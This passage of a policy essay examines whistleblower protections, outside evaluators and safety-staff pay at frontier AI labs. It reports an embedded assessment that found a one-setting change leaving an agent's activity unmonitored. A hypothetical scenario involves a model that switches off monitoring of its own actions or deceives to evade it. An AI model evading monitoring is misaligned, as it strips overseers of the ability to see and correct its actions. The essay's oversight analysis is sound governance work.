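Much of the debate in Congress has been about other safeguards. A House bill from July would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition urged senators to set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and leave strong state laws in place. The coalition called these the minimum and listed whistleblower protection among the other measures that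 deserved attention.

The European Union protects more people. Its AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to anyone who reports a breach of the Act in connection with their work, and this part of the Act has applied since August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Covering relatives could matter in San Francisco, where, according to the institute, both members of a couple often work in AI. In some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, the directive also protects people who go to the press, which SB 53 does not explicitly do.

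The EU's whistleblower directive covers only breaches of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could often describe an ignored danger as a breach. A larger limitation is that EU countries carry out the directive through their own employment laws, which would probably not help a researcher in California win back a job.

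### Whether anyone acts on a warning

Labs also make their own promises to staff who raise concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on what their published safety frameworks say about speaking up:

| Company | Score | What its framework offered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation, a route to the board, limits on non-disparagement agreements |
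| G42 | 90% | Anonymous reports and a promise to deal with them promptly |
| Microsoft | 75% | Existing reporting channels, with anonymity and protection from retaliation |
| xAI | 75% | Whistleblower protection, including for reports to government about imminent threats |
| OpenAI | 25% | A whistleblower policy, but no promise not to retaliate |

Most of the other seven scored 10% or lower. These scores measure written promises in one document per company, so a lab with a good policy elsewhere could score badly. A company may also treat its staff better or worse than its framework suggests.

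The version of Anthropic's policy behind its score let staff report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to members of the board if the report was about that officer's own conduct. The board option is a sensible precaution because the officer helps make the final decision on releases. But the channel was for breaches of the policy, so an employee who thought the policy itself was too weak would have had no breach to report.

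SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees anonymously report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its directors and senior officers, except any accused of wrongdoing. Managers can still reject a warning under these rules, but it is harder for them to hide it.

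The company may still identify an anonymous reporter, however. If only five people worked on a test, it can probably guess who complained, and the institute notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid the company from finding out. The law also may not protect an employee who sincerely reports a danger on thin evidence, because employees need only good faith to use the internal channel but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation.

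Taking a concern to the board is useful only if the directors can act on it and management tolerates the contact. OpenAI's framework allows the board to reverse decisions by the company's leaders. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says that human resources gave him a formal warning for sending the directors a memo after a serious security incident. In the memo, he wrote that the company's secrets were poorly protected against foreign spies. He says the company later told him the memo was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again. This is only his side of the story, but if it is accurate, the company treated a report to its own board as disloyalty.

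A report to the government may also achieve little. SB 53 can protect an employee who reports a danger even if the company has broken no law. But the institute points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and that the state office receiving incident reports has no clear power to make a company change course.

The attorney general must publish anonymised totals of these employee reports every year, starting in January 2027. The totals will be the first regular public count of the concerns that lab staff take to the state. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests.

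### Reviewers from outside the lab

Whistleblower protections do little to counter motivated reasoning, because people have to notice a problem before they can report it. A reviewer with no stake in the company might notice problems that its staff have come to overlook.

One option is a compliance review, in which outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework. In the lightest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads some documents when the company asks it to, and the findings delay nothing. In the most thorough version, accountants and AI specialists examine the company's technical systems every year, and the company postpones certain steps until it complies in the most important areas.

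In the version of its policy assessed for the scores above, Anthropic promised a review about once a year that would check only whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a review would not catch a tester who ran every test and then found reasons to dismiss the worrying results.

Embedded assessments go further by giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. METR found that part of the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting removed the label, so the agent's activity went unmonitored. METR also found a bug that left some agents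 unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

Anthropic's staff had missed these problems, but this does not show that working for Anthropic had biased them, because people new to a project often find bugs that others have missed. The better argument for embedded assessors is that they can reach their own conclusions from the evidence that insiders used. If insiders' conclusions were repeatedly more favourable than the assessors', that would suggest a bias.

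The second assessment, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, showed how a company can limit what evaluators learn. METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site, four more than planned. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

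Dario Amodei has since promised outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, with desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk assessors. Under his proposal, the company could remove sensitive information from their reports but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman has also promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Constantin reported that House Democrats asked him in October to keep OpenAI's pause in place until independent oversight existed.

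Evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have no significant commercial ties to the lab and that their pay never depend on what they find. Illinois's SB 315, a state AI law, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, so the audited company will choose the auditor and presumably pay them. In a study by Moore and colleagues, auditors were more lenient when they thought the company had hired them.

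Access can influence an evaluator much as a fee can, since METR cannot do this work unless labs give it access. The promises from Amodei and Altman are voluntary, so a lab that dislikes one report can decline to arrange another. Some possible contracts would let the lab block publication, as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place.

A contract would better protect evaluators' independence if it ran for a fixed period and the lab could end it early only for a serious security breach. If several labs paid into a common fund and someone outside the labs assigned the evaluators, no lab could reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

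None of the twelve companies promised in its framework not to interfere with outside findings, and all twelve scored zero on this point. Even so, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a report on frontier risks and let it publish without their approval, although METR did not mark every place in the report where it had left out supporting details.

Evaluators who spend years inside a lab may also come to think like its staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them, making them wait before they take a job at a lab they have assessed, and having colleagues who work elsewhere check their findings. The drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn the lab's systems from the beginning. The waiting period may put off good candidates, since labs are the most obvious place for them to work next, and few people have the necessary skills.

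### Changing how labs pay safety staff

Paying safety staff entirely in cash would leave them with no unvested shares to lose and no stake in the company's share price.

A large lab could afford to replace its safety researchers' shares with cash. If 100 researchers each received $700,000 a year in shares, this would cost $70 million a year. For a company with Anthropic's personnel costs, that is an increase of about 1%, even if it saved nothing by issuing fewer shares.

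Researchers might prefer shares to cash. Anyone at Anthropic who was paid in cash would have missed the rise in the company's value before its stock-market listing. Some researchers would move to a team that still received shares, or to a competitor. If the lab let each person choose, the people who already worried most about their independence would probably take cash, while those most influenced by money would keep their shares.

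Cash would also leave the influence of the job itself, which biased even the flat-fee advisers studied by Moore and colleagues.

A more modest change would let shares keep vesting for anyone who is fired or resigns after raising a good-faith safety objection. The researcher in the earlier example, who leaves after one year of a four-year grant when the shares have quadrupled in value, forfeits $12 million. One more year of vesting would reduce that loss to $8 million, and full vesting would eliminate it.

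Anyone planning to leave could file a weak safety complaint first and collect millions. To discourage this, the contract could require the employee to have complained some months before leaving and on reasonable grounds, and could let an outside arbitrator settle disputes. The researcher would still own shares, and so have a reason to hope that any flaw they found was minor. The arrangement would therefore help researchers speak candidly more than it would help them judge independently. The first request in the Right to Warn letter would not achieve even the gain in candour, because it protects only vested benefits.

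### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence that a legal remedy can change behaviour comes from the rewards for exposing fraud in American health care. SB 53 offers no such reward. If it paid informants the fraud law's highest rate, 30%, on its maximum penalty of $1 million, they would receive $300,000, which is little compensation for someone who stands to lose $12 million in shares.

Protecting people who speak up without also rewarding them has a longer history in finance, but Sayidali and colleagues note that this protection came late. Congress passed one set of rules after Enron collapsed and another after the 2008 financial crisis, and regulators later added measures against companies' use of contracts to buy silence. This suggests that lawmakers rarely anticipate every way of keeping people quiet, but it does not show how many more people spoke up because of the rules.

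Homewood and colleagues cite research that found employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. A lab's testers might likewise document their work more carefully if they knew it would be reviewed. But a carefully documented verdict can still be biased.

Embedded assessors have precedents too. American regulators station at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant and keep staff permanently at the largest banks. These arrangements show that companies can host outsiders for years without losing control of their secrets, but not that the outsiders stay independent. The regulator in Kwak's anecdote, for example, evidently identified with the bank.

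Formal independence also helps only in part, since Boeing could still punish its delegated engineers through their pay after giving them separate managers.

### A finding shared with an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher at a San Francisco lab discovers that a model due for release can sometimes switch off the monitoring of its own actions. A manager wants to investigate after the launch. The researcher sends a short summary, without code, to an outside evaluator already working with the lab. The lab says the finding was confidential and fires the researcher.

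| Rule or promise | Would it protect the researcher? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | An outside evaluator is not on its list of recipients |
| California's general whistleblower law | No | It covers reports to public bodies and to people inside the company |
| EU whistleblower directive | Probably not | The job is in California, and the evaluator is not a public authority |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No | It is still only a bill |
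| The Right to Warn requests | Possibly, if the lab had agreed to them | They include independent experts but make an exception for trade secrets |
| A promise not to stop staff criticising the lab | Probably not | The company objects to the disclosure, not to any criticism |
| The lab's contract with the evaluator | It depends on the terms | The contract could authorise staff to share such findings |

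The researcher would have been safer writing to the attorney general. SB 53 would protect that report if the researcher reasonably believed that the flaw created a catastrophic risk. If the model had used deception outside a test to evade monitoring, in a way that clearly increased that risk, the lab itself would have had to report the incident within 15 days. If it hadn't, any employee could have reported that failure.

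Sending the finding to both the evaluator and the attorney general would be riskier than sending it to the attorney general alone. The lab could argue that it fired the researcher only for telling the evaluator, and firing someone for that reason would be legal. The lab would have to meet SB 53's demanding standard of proof, but a clear breach of a confidentiality rule would help its case.

The law therefore steers the researcher away from the people most likely to understand the finding. An evaluator who works on monitoring could probably tell within a day whether the flaw was serious. The attorney general's office might have nobody able to do this, and the institute says California still needs to give its agencies access to that expertise.

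The lab may have good reasons for secrecy. A description of how to evade its monitoring could help an attacker, and anyone who stole the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, could run the model without the lab's safeguards. Outside reviewers can add to the danger. Homewood and colleagues mention an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a security weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive data at Capital One, a bank. They also cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. A lab cannot reasonably let each of several thousand employees decide alone which secrets are safe to share.

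A lab decides what counts as confidential, and it can apply the label to something merely embarrassing. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's main official reason for firing him was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, after removing the sensitive parts. When he asked what was confidential in it, he says, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, a timescale it had already discussed in public. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 is also partly about what staff may tell outsiders.

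A lab and its evaluator could settle most of this in advance. Their contract could name the evaluators whom staff may approach, list what staff must never share, such as model weights, and require everything else to stay on company computers. It could also bar the lab from disciplining anyone for telling those evaluators about a safety problem. Charnock and colleagues propose legal protection for evaluators who act in good faith, and the employees who talk to them need it at least as much. California could provide similar protection by adding approved evaluators to SB 53's list of recipients. The researcher could then get an expert opinion before the launch without revealing anything to the lab's competitors.
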